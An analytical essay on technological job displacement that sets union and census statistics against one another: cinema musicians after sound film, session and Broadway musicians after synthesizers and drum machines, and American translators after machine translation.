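The best count of working theatre musicians comes from the AFM, which collected 2 percent of its working members' income for a defence fund. In the financial year 1928–29, 19,780 theatre musicians paid. The number fell to 13,860 the next year and to 9,795 in 1930–31, a loss of 9,985, or half, over two years. The Bureau, which published the figures, printed the loss as 9,885 because of a subtraction error. In New York, the number of theatre musicians fell by a similar proportion, from 3,200 in 1928 to 1,500 in 1931.

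This count starts after some players had already gone. Kelley estimates that about 22,000 musicians played in cinema pits in 1926, which would make the total loss by 1931 about 12,000 if the two figures are comparable. The tax also didn't cover anyone outside the union. Most small-town musicians didn't belong to it, according to *Labor Troubles*, and the cinemas that could do without musicians altogether were the small ones that showed only films.

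Other estimates from the period differ by a factor of a hundred.

| Date | Estimate | Source |
|---|---|---|
| August 1928 | About 350 union jobs lost | Weber, in *Labor Troubles* |
| End of 1928 | Up to 2,600 theatre musicians looking for work | *Labor Troubles* |
| 1929 | 3,000 out of work | AFM, in *Labor Troubles* |
| 1929 | 10,000 out of work | Weber, in TIME |
| 1929 | 35,000 out of work | Musical Mutual Protective Union, in *Labor Troubles* |

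The estimates differ partly because they define job loss differently. A violinist who lost his cinema job and found a place in a hotel band had lost a job but was not out of work. The estimates also have different dates. In August 1928 few cinemas had sound, and the AFM had renegotiated only half of its 300 contracts. Motives probably explain the rest of the difference. Weber gave TIME the figure of 10,000 in the week after his union launched an advertising campaign against recorded music. The tax records show a fall of about 6,000 by 1929–30, and the fall did not reach 10,000 until a year later. By January 1937 TIME's *Music* column was stating the estimate as fact, writing that canned accompaniments had thrown 10,000 musicians into the streets by 1929. That figure is about right for 1931 but too high for 1929. The claim of 35,000 can't refer to cinema players alone, because it exceeds Kelley's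 figure for all of them by more than half.

### Sound film or the Depression

The stock market crashed in October 1929, in the middle of these losses, so some orchestras might have disappeared even without sound film. But cinemas did not dismiss their musicians for lack of customers, since weekly attendance rose from 50 million in 1926 to 90 million in 1930, according to Allegro. As attendance grew, musicians received a smaller share of ticket sales.

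To separate the two causes, the Bureau of Labor Statistics (1931) published a second study in November, on Washington, D.C. It chose the city because it believed that the Depression had affected Washington less than any other city of its size, and because every cinema there had installed sound. Most of the dismissals came at once, in October 1930, under a new agreement between the musicians' union and the theatre owners. Washington had separate cinemas for white and Black audiences. The white cinemas cut their permanent musicians from 170 to 70, and the Black cinemas from 23 to 2.

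In the Bureau's figures for the white cinemas, the number of musicians fell from 78 to 61 (22 percent) at three grand theatres with stage shows, and from 92 to 9 (90 percent) at the others, which showed only films. Both groups faced the same local economy, so the gap between them gives an estimate, by difference-in-differences, of sound film's effect on musicians' jobs. The estimate is rough because the grand theatres had also installed sound, and because the slump may have hurt large and small cinemas differently.

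The Depression later also put musicians out of work. When audiences shrank, theatre owners cut the stage shows first, along with the musicians who played for them. There were nearly 1,000 vaudeville theatres in 1922, but by 1931 the Palace in New York was the only leading "big time" house left. The slump also left fewer other jobs for displaced musicians.

### What happened to the displaced

A Bureau investigator followed up on 101 white musicians the Washington cinemas had dismissed, and visited about 50 homes. About a year after the dismissals, 11 had full-time work in music, mostly in restaurants and hotels, and 19 had part-time musical work. Another 21 had moved into other occupations, 22 had no job, and 20 had left the city. The Bureau could not trace the remaining 8.

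Many of those who found work earned much less than before. A widow with two children, who had made $42.50 a week as a cinema organist, took a department store job at $16 and later earned about $25 in a clothing store. Another organist, who had made $62, became chief usher at a theatre for $10 a week, plus $15 for doing its advertising, and later an assistant manager elsewhere at $40. A man who had once played with the singer Chaliapin at the opera in Petrograd put $5,000 into a music shop and was living off the capital. A few did better, including a musician who had studied law while he played and was working as a lawyer a week after his dismissal. He earned less than in the theatre but preferred his prospects.

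Radio paid small amounts to many musicians. One Washington station raised its payments to local musicians from $3,895 in 1929 to $35,331 in the first eight months of 1931. But the 81 musicians it used over four weeks in April 1931 earned about $63 each for the whole period, while theatre musicians averaged $75 to $90 a week. The Bureau could not determine whether the station hired unemployed players or people who already had other jobs.

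### Britain

British cinemas changed to sound a little later than American ones, but quickly. In Scotland, 70 musicians were out of work in September 1929, when 14 cinemas had sound equipment. A year later between 480 and 500 were out of work, and only 27 cinemas still lacked it. In *Screen Tests*, John Izod takes these figures from the records of the Musicians' Union. He explains that cinemas had earlier hired players from the declining music halls, so that by January 1928 the union had more members than ever and was winning wage increases in several cities. After the change to sound, so many experienced players were looking for work that managers could push wages down. The union lost members and had to dismiss some of its organisers. Teaching provided little alternative work, because the closing of the profession had also discouraged ambitious students.

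*When Squawkies Became Talkies*, a study that uses the union's records and the trade press, finds that cinema owners were eager to dismiss their orchestras as soon as they could, and that the dismissals added to the unemployment the Depression was already causing in British entertainment. The effects of sound film and the Depression are harder to separate in Britain than in Washington. In July 1931 an MP asked the Minister of Labour, Margaret Bondfield, how many musicians were unemployed and how far talking films were responsible. She replied that 4,478 had registered as wholly unemployed and that she had no information about the cause (Hansard, 1931).

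### Who gained

Soundtracks employed very few musicians. Weber put the number of Hollywood studio players at about 250 in 1930, and the union gave 300 in its advertisements. That was roughly one studio player for every 50 cinemas with sound equipment. These players had steady work at much higher pay, though the evidence for the size of the increase is a newspaper's remark that they were earning concert artists' wages for the first time in their lives. The union's Los Angeles branch was unusually optimistic about sound films, and its officer Edward Smith predicted that they would prove "a boon to musicians".

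The national union then capped the Hollywood players' work at nine hours a week. According to Pessimists Archive, the union's leaders feared that members who became rich would lose interest in collective bargaining. A cap would also have spread the recording work among more people. Musicians in New York discussed a similar rule in 1929, which would have limited each player to three hours of film work a day.

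Kraft's account gives geography and luck a larger role than Rosen's theory, in which small differences in talent decide who wins. Cinema players lost their jobs regardless of talent, skill or seniority, and those who stayed in the business had to move to centres such as Hollywood and New York. Most studio players were anonymous, unlike the recording stars in Rosen's theory, so they could not use fame to bargain.

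Projectionists gained too, for a while. In most unionised cinemas, two licensed operators replaced one operator and a boy helper, and by 1931 they earned from $85 a week to $150 or more in New York. Union membership figures give little support to the big cinema chains' claim that theatres had added more operators than the 10,000 or so musicians they had dropped. The projectionists' union, which also included stagehands and studio mechanics, grew by only about 7,700 members between 1926 and 1931. In Washington, the number of operators and assistants hardly changed, although 34 assistants became full operators and their pay rose from about $15 a week to at least $40. Displaced musicians did not fill the new posts. The gains began to erode as union contracts expired from August 1930. Better equipment had made projection more routine, and New York's operators accepted a 25 percent pay cut over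 two years.

### Film actors

With the arrival of sound, cinema audiences also expected actors to speak well. The economist F. Andrew Hanssen (2019) studied nearly 10,000 people who acted in films between 1920 and 1940. He found that career endings increased substantially during the transition, among minor actors as well as the famous stars whom film historians discuss. In *What's Wrong with the Way I Talk?* (2020), he also reports that sound generally raised hazard rates, meaning the chance that an actor still working would drop out of films in the next period.

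Hanssen's data have an advantage over the union's tax records because they follow individual careers before, during and after the change to sound, which matters because many acting careers end early anyway. But an actor who left films may have gone back to the stage, and career endings don't measure earnings. Sound also brought in about 2,800 newcomers, according to Actors' Equity, the stage actors' union. Silent actors could therefore lose their places to actors with a different skill, while most cinema musicians lost theirs to a recording. Work was scarcer for extras, who filled the crowd scenes. By 1930, 17,541 people had registered for such work, and there were about 800 jobs a day.

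### Advertisements, bans and a fund

According to Brooks, Weber thought resisting new technology was futile and looked for ways to adapt. His union instead tried to win over the public. In autumn 1929 some 600 newspapers carried its advertisement, which showed a robot plucking a harp while a muse wept and a dog howled. The union planned to spend up to $500,000, roughly $9 million in 2025 money. Members paid for the campaign through the 2 percent levy, but the public went on buying cinema tickets.

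Local 802, the union's New York branch, campaigned for the return of live music and stage acts. In 1936 nearly 5,000 people came to a meeting at the Manhattan Opera House to support the demand. Members picketed cinemas, handed out 10,000 placards for shop windows and then concentrated on RKO's 28 New York theatres. At the AFM's 1937 convention, the national union opposed the branch's proposals, which included a ban on recording, and Local 802 called off the campaign on 8 July.

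Theatre strikes had once been powerful because, as Weber pointed out, a theatre could not recover the income from a cancelled performance. A cinema showing sound films could stay open during a strike. Record companies, however, still needed musicians in the studio, so James Petrillo, the head of the Chicago branch, forbade his members to make records after 1 February 1937, as Down Beat's *95% of Music in Chicago Canned!* (1937) reported. According to TIME's *Music* column, the ban cost Chicago's players $125,000 in record and radio work, and recordings of all kinds had left 11,000 American musicians permanently unemployed.

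Petrillo succeeded Weber as national president in 1940. Two years later he pulled musicians out of every recording studio in the country and demanded a royalty on each record sold. President Roosevelt asked him to relent, but he refused. Some small companies gave in early and the big ones after 27 months, according to TIME's *LABOR* section of January 1948. Royalties came to $1,756,435 in 1946 and about $2 million in 1947. The union used the money to hire musicians for free public concerts, most of them outside New York, Chicago and Los Angeles.

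Kraft considers this a historic victory, because no union had ever made employers pay into a fund for workers whom technology had displaced. Brooks is less admiring, and writes that Petrillo's stated aim in 1942 was to destroy the record industry and that his conduct helped turn Congress against the union. Congress wrote the Lea Act to stop him from making radio stations hire standby musicians, although he won a test case in Chicago. By January 1948 he had begun a second, wider recording ban, according to TIME's *LABOR* section. The Taft-Hartley Act of 1947, which restricted unions, limited what he had won, but the royalty arrangement eventually led to the Music Performance Trust Fund, which paid for live performances.

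The fund was small compared with the losses. Weber had estimated in 1930 that sound film had cut musicians' income by $20 million, and the 1946 royalties came to less than a tenth of that. The money also went to people who were still playing. The Washington organist who had taken a job in a clothing store would have received nothing unless she had returned to music and got a place in one of the concerts.

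## Synthesizers, drum machines and samplers

Synthesizers, drum machines and samplers let one person make new music that sounds like a band or a string section, whereas a record could replace an orchestra only with music that an orchestra had already played. A synthesizer generates sound electronically, and a drum machine plays programmed rhythms. A sampler stores a short recording, such as one note on a violin, and plays it back at any pitch.

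Some people feared for live music in general. In February 1969 the New Zealand newspaper The Press asked, in *The New Moog Music*, who would pay to hear the greatest living pianist once a machine could outdo him. But a synthesizer still needed a player or a programmer, and audiences could still go to concerts. The musicians most at risk were those hired to fill out someone else's sound, including session players in recording studios and pit musicians, who accompany stage shows.

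### The Moog and the American union

Robert Moog, an engineer in Trumansburg, New York, built his first synthesizer modules in 1964. Some generated tones, and others filtered them or shaped how each note began and faded. The user connected the modules with cables. From 1967 he sold complete systems for about $10,000 each, mainly to studios and wealthy musicians (Pinch and Trocco, 1998, *The Social Construction of the Early Electronic Music Synthesizer*). Then Wendy Carlos's *Switched-On Bach*, an album of Bach played on a Moog, became one of the best-selling classical records ever. In 1969 Moog's New York representative sold forty systems to commercial music producers.

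The AFM, the union that had fought sound film forty years earlier, feared for its members' jobs and negotiated a restriction that kept the Moog out of commercial work for a time. Robert Moog complained that the union imagined a machine with a button marked "Jascha Heifetz" that would produce a great violinist. Pinch and Trocco also describe a quarrel over an appearance on the *Today* television show, when the electricians' union and the musicians' union each claimed the right to switch on and operate the synthesizer. Their only source is a 1996 interview with Dave Borden, one of the first musicians to use a Moog. A win for the musicians' union would have secured work for one musician, but not for the string players whose sound the machine imitated.

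The price of a Moog was probably not what protected string players. In 1987, according to the hi-fi magazine Stereophile, American union rules required at least $69 an hour per player for recording, with a three-hour minimum, so a twenty-piece string section cost at least $4,140 a session. $10,000 in 1969 was worth about $31,000 in 1987, so a machine that could really replace the section would have paid for itself in about eight sessions, even with an operator on double pay.

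The early Moog could not do that. It played one note at a time, so musicians had to build chords by layering recordings. Changing the connections took so long that Borden's band, Mother Mallard, showed cartoons between pieces. Producers who tried to copy Carlos were disappointed, and the market for the large systems collapsed in 1970. The union's restriction may have saved some bookings, but many of those would have survived anyway because of the machine's shortcomings.

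The early winners included people who sold sounds that no orchestra could make. Borden earned a few thousand dollars for three minutes of sound for *The Exorcist*, about a morning's work. Others wrote electronic signatures for companies, each a few seconds long. *The History and Semiotics of Early Electronic Advertising Music* (Temple, 2017) cites an estimate that Americans could hear Eric Siday's signature for CBS's colour programmes 19 times a day in the mid-1960s. By the late 1990s, a one-second tone that Suzanne Ciani made for AT&T played 280 million times a day. These composers reached audiences as large as any in Rosen's superstar theory without becoming famous. Siday, for example, remained unknown outside advertising.

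By the early 1980s synthesizers were much cheaper. Moog's former company made one for the electronics chain Radio Shack that sold for $499.95, about what three session players together earned for one minimum booking. It was a simple instrument and could not replace a string section, but Pinch and Trocco write that engineers eventually made synthesizers that were, for most purposes, indistinguishable from conventional instruments.

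By 1984 the threat to working musicians was easier to see. That year the musician and engineer Don Lewis arrived at a Hyatt convention centre in Oakland, California, and found pickets outside. He could recreate the sound of a full band alone on his Live Electronic Orchestra, which he had built from a Hammond organ and several synthesizers. According to Tedium (2025), he assumed the protest was against the Hyatt until he saw his own name on the signs, which described him as a non-union musician. The picketers therefore objected to his status as well as to his machine.

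### The British motion of 1982

The British Musicians' Union is often said to have banned synthesizers. According to MusicRadar's *The day the loony Musicians' Union tried to kill the synthesiser*, on 23 May 1982 the union passed a motion for an outright ban in response to the American singer Barry Manilow replacing several orchestral players with synthesizer players for a tour. Duxson (2022), in *The UK Musicians Union tried to ban synths 40 years ago today*, attributes the motion only to the union's Central London Branch.

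A branch could call for a ban, but only the national union could have tried to impose one across Britain. Both accounts are magazine pieces written long afterwards, and both mention that 23 May was Robert Moog's birthday. The branch motion is the safer claim. MusicRadar dates the end of the ban to 1997. If a ban did last 15 years, it had little visible effect, since British bands such as the Human League went on making hit records with synthesizers.

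The union had shown earlier that it could enforce a restriction when it controlled the supply of players. From 1965 to 1978 it embargoed the recording of library music, the ready-made tracks that film and television producers license. *Under suspicion* (Roy, 2023) uses archives to show how strongly the union's stance shaped that industry and the lives of London session musicians. Such an embargo works because producers who want a string section need string players, so it has little effect on a producer who can use a synthesizer instead.

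Manilow's tour replaced string players with a smaller number of synthesizer players. MusicRadar's *It's cheating if you like for somebody who can't play an instrument* recounts a 1983 debate between the writer Ray Hammond and the singer Peter Gabriel. Hammond feared that synthesizers would put people who played formulaic music out of a job, but he and Gabriel agreed that great players would always be able to do things that a computer couldn't.

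### Session drummers

The drummer Hal Blaine played on 42 number-one songs and was in constant demand in the 1960s, but the calls later stopped. He blamed drum machines and changing tastes. At 74, he told the Los Angeles Times (*Beat at their own game*, 2003) that he would be homeless without his pension, though he had also lost his house and yacht in a divorce.

Jimmy Bralower, a New York session drummer, felt threatened when a Roland TR-808 drum machine arrived in the studio in the 1980s, because it could play rhythms that he couldn't. He learned to program it and went on to work on Peter Gabriel's *So* and Steve Winwood's *Back in the High Life*. Some producers were embarrassed enough to ask whether they could leave his name off the credits. He later became a vice president at Atlantic Records. Jim Keltner, a leading session drummer of the 1970s, had a colleague who planned to move from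 Los Angeles back to Tulsa because machines were taking the work. Keltner told him to buy one instead.

Autor and Thompson's theory of expertise fits this change well. A drum machine replaces the physical skill of playing, which takes years to learn, but a person still chooses the rhythm. Rick Rubin, who produced records for the Beastie Boys and Johnny Cash, said that making a beat was now "more about the idea than the skill". Drummers like Bralower had good ideas about rhythm, but so did people who had never played the drums, and the machine let those people compete with him.

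Rubin also thought that hip-hop had taught listeners to prefer a machine's perfectly regular beat. If he was right, drummers could not have kept the work by accepting lower fees. Most theories of automation assume that customers want the same product for less money, but in this case the drum machine changed what they wanted.

The same article gives several other reasons for the decline of session work. After the Beatles and the Rolling Stones, many bands played on their own records. Film and television producers moved recording abroad, where it cost less, and album sales fell. Hal Espinosa, president of the Los Angeles musicians' union, blamed new technology for the loss of the 11 or 12 television variety shows that had kept him running between studios in the 1960s. But networks may have dropped those shows because viewers lost interest. Blaine's own generation had once been the newcomers,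 and older players said they were "wrecking the business", which is how they became known as the Wrecking Crew.

The drummers in the article were among the most successful of their time, so they are a poor guide to what happened to ordinary players. The trade magazine Mix reported that the Los Angeles musicians whom producers called first in the late 1970s were still working and that most were busy. Even so, Rick Marotta, who had played for Steely Dan and Paul Simon, said in 2003 that he couldn't make a living from sessions alone. He was composing for the television comedy *Everybody Loves Raymond*, and one of his well-known peers was working at a car dealership.

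Studios became less profitable too. In 1988, Los Angeles operators complained of expensive equipment, smaller budgets from record companies, computerized music and hundreds of studios in the homes of rock stars and producers. One said in the Los Angeles Times article *Record Studios Face the Music* that his net profit had fallen from an average of 22 percent to 10 percent in a good year. The gains went to producers and to artists who could now record at home. Bralower pointed out that nobody had been able to make an album alone before, and worried that the new freedom was creating a generation of musical loners.

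### The Broadway strike of 2003

Unlike session players, Broadway musicians were protected by a contract that set a minimum orchestra size for each theatre. Producers had wanted to escape the minimums for decades. In the 1970s Gerald Schoenfeld, a theatre owner, threatened to use a Moog synthesizer if the musicians went on strike over them, according to Allegro's *Broadway Epilogue* (2003), an article by the union's lawyer Leonard Leibowitz. The musicians still went on strike in 1975, for 25 days.

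In 2003 the Broadway producers had a "virtual orchestra", a set of synthesizers and samplers that could accompany a whole show. The minimum in the large theatres was 24 to 26 musicians, and the producers put the cost of each at $88,000 in salary and benefits, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Broadway Strike Turns Into Musical Showstopper*. *Broadway Musicians Take a Stand* (Elsila 2003), an account in the union's magazine, reports that the producers spent up to $100,000 per show on the new equipment. If the $88,000 is an annual figure, the equipment cost less than three weeks' pay for 24 musicians. Cinema owners in the 1920s had needed months to recover the cost of sound equipment.

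| Stage | Minimum in the largest theatres | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Before the strike | 24 to 26 | Los Angeles Times |
| Producers' opening proposal, 4 February | None | Elsila |
| Producers' better final offer | 15 | Allegro |
| Offer to apply if musicians rejected the deal | 13 | Elsila |
| Settlement, 11 March | 18 or 19 | Elsila |

Untapped Cities' *March 7-11, 2003 Strike* (2020) gives another figure, as few as seven, for the number of players the producers wanted alongside the machine. It also reports that 325 musicians, 650 actors and 350 stagehands were on strike.

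The actors and stagehands decided the outcome. The producers had promised to keep the shows running with virtual orchestras, according to the Southeast Missourian's *Broadway musicians end strike, cut number of players*, but they could not replace the cast with a machine. Every musical closed except *Cabaret*, which had a separate contract. Actors' Equity, the actors' union, said its members did not wish to perform to virtual orchestras. Cinemas in 1929 had no cast to walk out, and the projectionists, who could have stopped the films, were earning more because of the new equipment.

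The union also took care to keep the virtual orchestra out of the theatres. Leibowitz explains that once the public had heard virtual orchestras, the musicians' future would have depended on whether audiences could tell the difference, and many theatregoers were tourists used to mechanical accompaniment at home. The union's own side thus admitted that quality alone might not have protected its members.

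After four days, Mayor Michael Bloomberg summoned both sides to overnight talks with a mediator. The union accepted a minimum of 19 musicians in six of the largest theatres and 18 in the other seven, fixed for ten years. Shows already running kept their old minimums. The union also won a ban on "walkers", musicians whom producers had to pay even though they didn't play. Elsila calculates that the deal cut 93 guaranteed chairs, worth about $8 million a year at $88,000 each. He thinks the real loss was smaller, because many of the smaller theatres employed more musicians than they had to.

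Leibowitz went further and argued that lower minimums might not eliminate any jobs. He wrote that the number of musicians' jobs on Broadway rose substantially after both the 1975 and 1993 cuts, and that *Wicked* and *Gypsy* were about to open with orchestras of 24. He had helped negotiate the settlement he was defending, and he gave no totals. Even if he was right, the increase could have come from more shows. For example, if Broadway went from ten shows with 25 musicians each to fifteen with 18 each, total employment would rise by 8 percent, from 250 to 270, while each orchestra shrank by 28 percent. Whether the cuts helped would depend on how many of the five extra shows opened because orchestras had become cheaper.

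### More musicians, or fewer?

Synthesizers very likely created more musicians, if the word covers anyone who makes music. Radio Shack sold an estimated 23,000 of its $499.95 synthesizers in two years, and by 1990 Americans were spending about $3 billion a year on synthesizers, according to Pinch and Trocco. But these numbers measure purchases, and many of the buyers never earned anything from music.

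Union figures show a decline instead. The Los Angeles branch of the AFM once had 16,000 members, but had fewer than 9,000 by 2003. Its musicians' recording engagements fell by more than a fifth, from more than 30,000 in a year in the late 1990s to 23,500 in 2002. The Los Angeles Times presented the engagement figures as numbers of musicians, but they are far larger than the branch's membership, so they almost certainly count bookings. New York's Local 802, the largest branch, had about 10,000 members in 2011, according to NYU Libraries' *American Federation of Musicians, Local 802 Records*. However, union rolls leave out most people who record at home, and members may leave for reasons unrelated to machines. The fall in bookings also came almost two decades after the TR-808 appeared, when film work was moving abroad.

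A national headcount is a better measure of the occupation as a whole, but the US census records a person's main job, so it would not count several of the people in this story as musicians. Marotta's friend at the car dealership would be counted under whatever job he did there, and Bralower as a manager. A teenager who works in a supermarket and sells a few beats online would be counted as a supermarket worker.

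Session players earned a minimum of $69 an hour in 1987, worth about $190 in 2024 money and more than four times the 2024 median for American musicians with employers. A musician who moved from session work to ordinary work could therefore take a large cut in hourly pay and still be a musician in every official count. The figures don't show that musicians' pay fell, because the 1987 rate applied to a well-paid kind of work and the 2024 median covers all kinds.

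If one synthesizer player on double pay replaces the twenty-piece string section, the payment to musicians for a session falls from $4,140 to $414. Producers would have to order ten times as many string parts for musicians to earn as much in total as before, and even then the money would go to keyboard players. The union figures can't show whether demand grew that much for any instrument, because they don't separate the instruments that machines imitated from the ones they didn't.

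A difference-in-differences study could estimate any harm to drummers by comparing them with, say, saxophonists before and after 1980, when drum machines had become convincing and imitation saxophones had not. But the comparison would exaggerate the harm if producers used the money they saved on drummers to hire saxophonists. It would understate the harm if producers used the same computer to make whole records without hiring anyone, because saxophonists would lose work too.

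## What employment and wage statistics show for translators

The number of American jobs for interpreters and translators grew by 49.4 percent between 2008 and 2018, according to official figures that Rosalsky cited in *Planet Money*. It has hardly changed since 2018. Estimates of the occupation's size also differ by source. These figures alone don't show how translation software affected jobs, although the growth looks like good evidence for the complementarity claim because Google released its translation app and switched to neural translation during the same decade.

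### Three counts of one occupation

The Bureau of Labor Statistics, which surveys employers, found about 53,000 interpreters and translators on payrolls in 2025. Its total including the self-employed is 73,900 jobs. The Census Bureau asks a sample of households what work their members do. Its 2024 figure was 82,682 people, according to Data USA, a website that republishes government statistics.

| Count | Who is in it | Latest figure |
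|---|---|---|
| Employer survey | Employees | About 53,000 (2025) |
| Bureau's total of jobs | Employees and the self-employed | 73,900 (2025) |
| Household survey | Everyone who gave it as their occupation | 82,682 (2024) |

The household figure is probably the highest because people in that survey describe their own work. A bilingual school assistant who spends most of the day interpreting for parents may call herself an interpreter, while the school lists her as an assistant. Anyone who compared an early figure from the employer survey with a later one from the household survey would find growth of about 55 percent, even though there was none.

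All three counts combine translators with interpreters, so a rise in interpreting can hide a fall in translation. Schools employ 23.8 percent of the translators and interpreters in the household survey and hospitals employ 12.6 percent, and most of these workers probably interpret. Demand for interpreters can also grow for reasons that don't affect translators, and the Bureau mentions video relay services, which let deaf people make calls through a sign language interpreter.

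### Fast growth, then almost none

Rosalsky warned that the Bureau changed its methods after 2018, which makes its later figures a poor guide to growth. Those figures changed little anyway, from 75,300 jobs in 2024 to 73,900 in 2025, a fall of 2 percent. The employer survey showed just over 50,000 employees in 2021, according to the OECD's *Bridging language barriers* (2023). *Working with AI* (2025), which scores occupations by how well generative AI applies to their work, lists 51,560. Interpreters and translators have the highest score, so employment in the occupation that looks most exposed to AI had not yet fallen by this measure.

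The household survey found 81,854 people in the occupation in 2018, 1 percent fewer than in 2024. Data USA describes that 1 percent as annual growth, but it is the total for six years. The survey is also too small to detect modest changes. Its margin of error is about 7,000 people for 2024 and 12 percentage points for the change from the previous year, so it might not establish a one-year decline of 10 percent.

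Rosalsky also reported, using Census Bureau data, that the number of interpreters and translators grew by 11 percent between 2020 and 2023. If those data are comparable with the household figures, there were about 74,600 in 2020, some 9 percent fewer than in 2018. In that case, most of the growth was a recovery from the pandemic, when courts and schools closed and needed fewer interpreters.

The Financial Times newsletter reports that growth in the number of translators nearly stopped around 2010, as Google Translate became popular. The number has fallen markedly in the last five years, and translators' share of US employment is almost 20 percent below its peak.

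These findings are hard to reconcile with the official counts, in which jobs grew 49.4 percent over ten years, an average of 4.1 percent a year. But the Financial Times counted only employees, while the Bureau's job totals normally include the self-employed, so freelancers may account for much of the difference.

An occupation's share of employment can also fall when nobody loses a job. If total employment grows by 10 percent and the number of translators stays the same, their share falls by 9 percent. With the same growth, the number of translators must fall by 12 percent for their share to fall by 20 percent. The employer survey shows no such fall between 2021 and 2025, so either the peak came earlier or the Financial Times used a different survey. Translator employment has clearly not kept up with employment in the rest of the economy, but the evidence that it has shrunk is weaker.

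The timing of the slowdown suggests that Google Translate played a part, but other events around 2010 may also have contributed. The United States was coming out of a deep recession, which had cut the budgets of the schools and local governments that hire interpreters. It was also withdrawing its troops from Iraq, where the military had used thousands of interpreters, although the surveys may never have counted those who worked abroad. The national trend doesn't show how much of the slowdown was due to Google Translate and how much to these other events.

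### Above the median and below the average

American interpreters and translators who were not self-employed had median pay of $60,170 in May 2025, 18 percent more than the $50,980 for all occupations. But the Financial Times reports that translators' typical wages are now, for the first time, consistently below the average for the whole economy.

Median pay for interpreters and translators was $59,440 in 2024, 15 percent less than the average U.S. pay of $69,878 reported by Data USA. A typical translator can still earn more than a typical American worker, because very high salaries pull up the average but not the median.

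| Comparison | Interpreters and translators | All workers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median of employees, May 2025 | $60,170 | $50,980 | 18 percent above |
| Median of translators against the average of all workers, 2024 | $59,440 | $69,878 | 15 percent below |
| Average in the household survey, 2024 | $47,046 | $69,878 | 33 percent below |

The last row is lower still, partly because of working hours. The Bureau calculates its annual figure by multiplying the median hourly wage, $28.93, by 2,080 hours, or 40 hours a week for a full year. But part-time work is common among interpreters and translators. Someone earning the 2024 median hourly wage would make $47,046 by working about 32 hours a week, so short hours alone could explain the gap between the two surveys. Low earnings among freelancers may also contribute, since the Bureau's wage figures exclude freelancers.

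The trend in translators' pay also depends on the comparison. According to the Financial Times, their pay relative to the average peaked around 2010 and then fell, but it has barely moved relative to the median in recent years. Rosalsky reported that translators earned $57,090 in 2023, about 19 percent more than the typical American worker. The gap was 18 percent in 2025. Translators' median pay rose by 5 percent between 2023 and 2025, roughly in line with consumer prices.

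Translators' wages can fall behind the average even when nothing has happened to translators, for instance if the pay of surgeons and software engineers rises quickly. A fairer test would compare translators with other occupations that paid about the same in 2010. That test would still cover only employees, and agencies can cut a freelancer's rates between one job and the next. Measuring freelancers' pay requires surveys of translators' incomes.

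### The jobs that never appeared

The best evidence on how Google Translate affected employment comes from Llanos-Paredes and Frey, who compared 695 local labour markets rather than relying on the national trend. They used local interest in Google Translate as a proxy for its use, and tested whether the number of translators and interpreters grew more slowly after 2010 where use was higher.

Coconote's *AI Impact on Translation Jobs* (2025), a summary of a lecture on the research, reports that each 1 percent increase in the use of machine translation reduced the growth of translator employment by 0.7 percentage points. For example, if the number of translators in a city would otherwise have grown by 20 percent, from 1,000 to 1,200, a 1 percent increase in machine translation use would leave the city with 1,193.

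Llanos-Paredes and Frey checked this result in two ways. They used an instrumental variable, since a shortage of translators might drive people to the software, and the relationship was still negative. They also ran placebo regressions, which repeat the analysis where the software should have no effect, such as in a period before it existed or an occupation that doesn't depend on languages. If the software seems to reduce employment there too, something else must be driving the result.

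Frey concludes from these estimates that about 28,000 more translator jobs would have emerged between 2010 and 2023 without widespread machine translation. The household survey implies that there were roughly 83,000 interpreters and translators in 2023. If that is the right base, machine translation left the occupation about a quarter smaller than the roughly 111,000 it would otherwise have reached.

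The 28,000 figure is an estimate of slower growth, so it need not include many layoffs. An agency with ten translators in 2010 might have laid no one off and still had ten in 2023, when it would otherwise have had thirteen. The people who would have filled the other three jobs lost out, though most of them probably never knew it. This kind of displacement affects people entering the profession later more than those already in it, and a headcount can't reveal it because the jobs never existed.

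The study's findings on translators' wages are less clear. According to Mindplex's *AI Translation Revolution Crushes Language Jobs* (2025), wages dipped after Google Translate appeared and recovered as translators moved to complex work that the software couldn't do. That would fit Autor and Thompson's theory that pay rises when a machine takes the easier tasks. But average pay would also recover if the worst-paid translators left the occupation, even if nobody else got a raise.

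### How far to trust the estimate

Gabriel Fairman, founder of the translation software company wxrks, thinks the study misunderstands the industry, as Gomes reports in *Is Google Translate Replacing Translators?*, an article on the company's website. He points out that ordinary people use Google Translate to read web pages, while large companies buy most translation through long-term contracts. Local searches for Google Translate may therefore be weak evidence about these companies.

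He is right that search interest is a rough measure, but random errors in a measure usually make an effect look smaller than it is. His objection would overturn the result only if places with many searches differed from others in a way that also held back translators' jobs. For example, people in those places may have been quick to adopt new technology in general, and hospitals there may have switched early to video interpreters, who could live anywhere. A good instrumental variable would remove this problem, but one related to the spread of smartphones might not.

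Fairman also argues that translation jobs may have moved to countries such as Brazil and Vietnam instead of disappearing. The study can't rule this out because it covers only the United States. Cheap online communication made it easier to hire abroad over the same years, regardless of improvements in translation software. The loss to American translators is the same either way, but a worldwide estimate would be smaller than 28,000 if translators elsewhere gained the work.

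Similar movements within the United States could bias the estimate in either direction. If a company in Denver starts using Google Translate and drops its freelancer in Miami, the job disappears in Miami, where the use of the software has not changed. The estimate would then understate the effect. If a translator moves from Denver to Miami for lack of work, Denver loses one translator and Miami gains one, so the difference between the two cities exaggerates the national loss.

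The national total of 28,000 is less certain than the local comparison for another reason. Comparing places can show only the differences between them. If cheaper translation helped American companies sell more abroad, and they then ordered more translation everywhere, the gain would be about the same in all 695 places and the comparison would not show it. The complementarity claim predicts this kind of gain. Llanos-Paredes and Frey therefore have good evidence that the software displaced translators where people used it most, but weaker evidence about the net effect nationwide.

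The employment data are also sparse. According to Coconote, they come from the American Community Survey, a large household survey run by the Census Bureau. Its public files cover about 1% of Americans each year, and an average local labour market has only about 120 interpreters and translators, so the files would typically include about one per market each year. Researchers can combine several years of data, and random noise in the job counts makes an estimate less precise without biasing it. Still, a figure as exact as 28,000 should come with a wide margin of error.

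### Languages in other people's jobs

Many people who are not translators, such as nurses, salespeople and hotel receptionists, use a foreign language at work. Frey and Llanos-Paredes (2025), in *Lost in translation*, report that better machine translation also reduced demand for their language skills. They analysed millions of job advertisements and found that requests for Spanish, Chinese, German, French and Japanese grew more slowly where people used machine translation more. The effect was smaller in IT and engineering, which Frey attributes to the complex conversations in those jobs.

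The 28,000 missing jobs don't include this effect. A hotel that no longer asks for Spanish still hires a receptionist, but Spanish speakers lose an advantage over other applicants. Fairman's claim that bilingualism is "more important than ever" is hard to reconcile with this finding. His objection that agencies seldom advertise for translators doesn't apply to hospitals or hotels, which do advertise.

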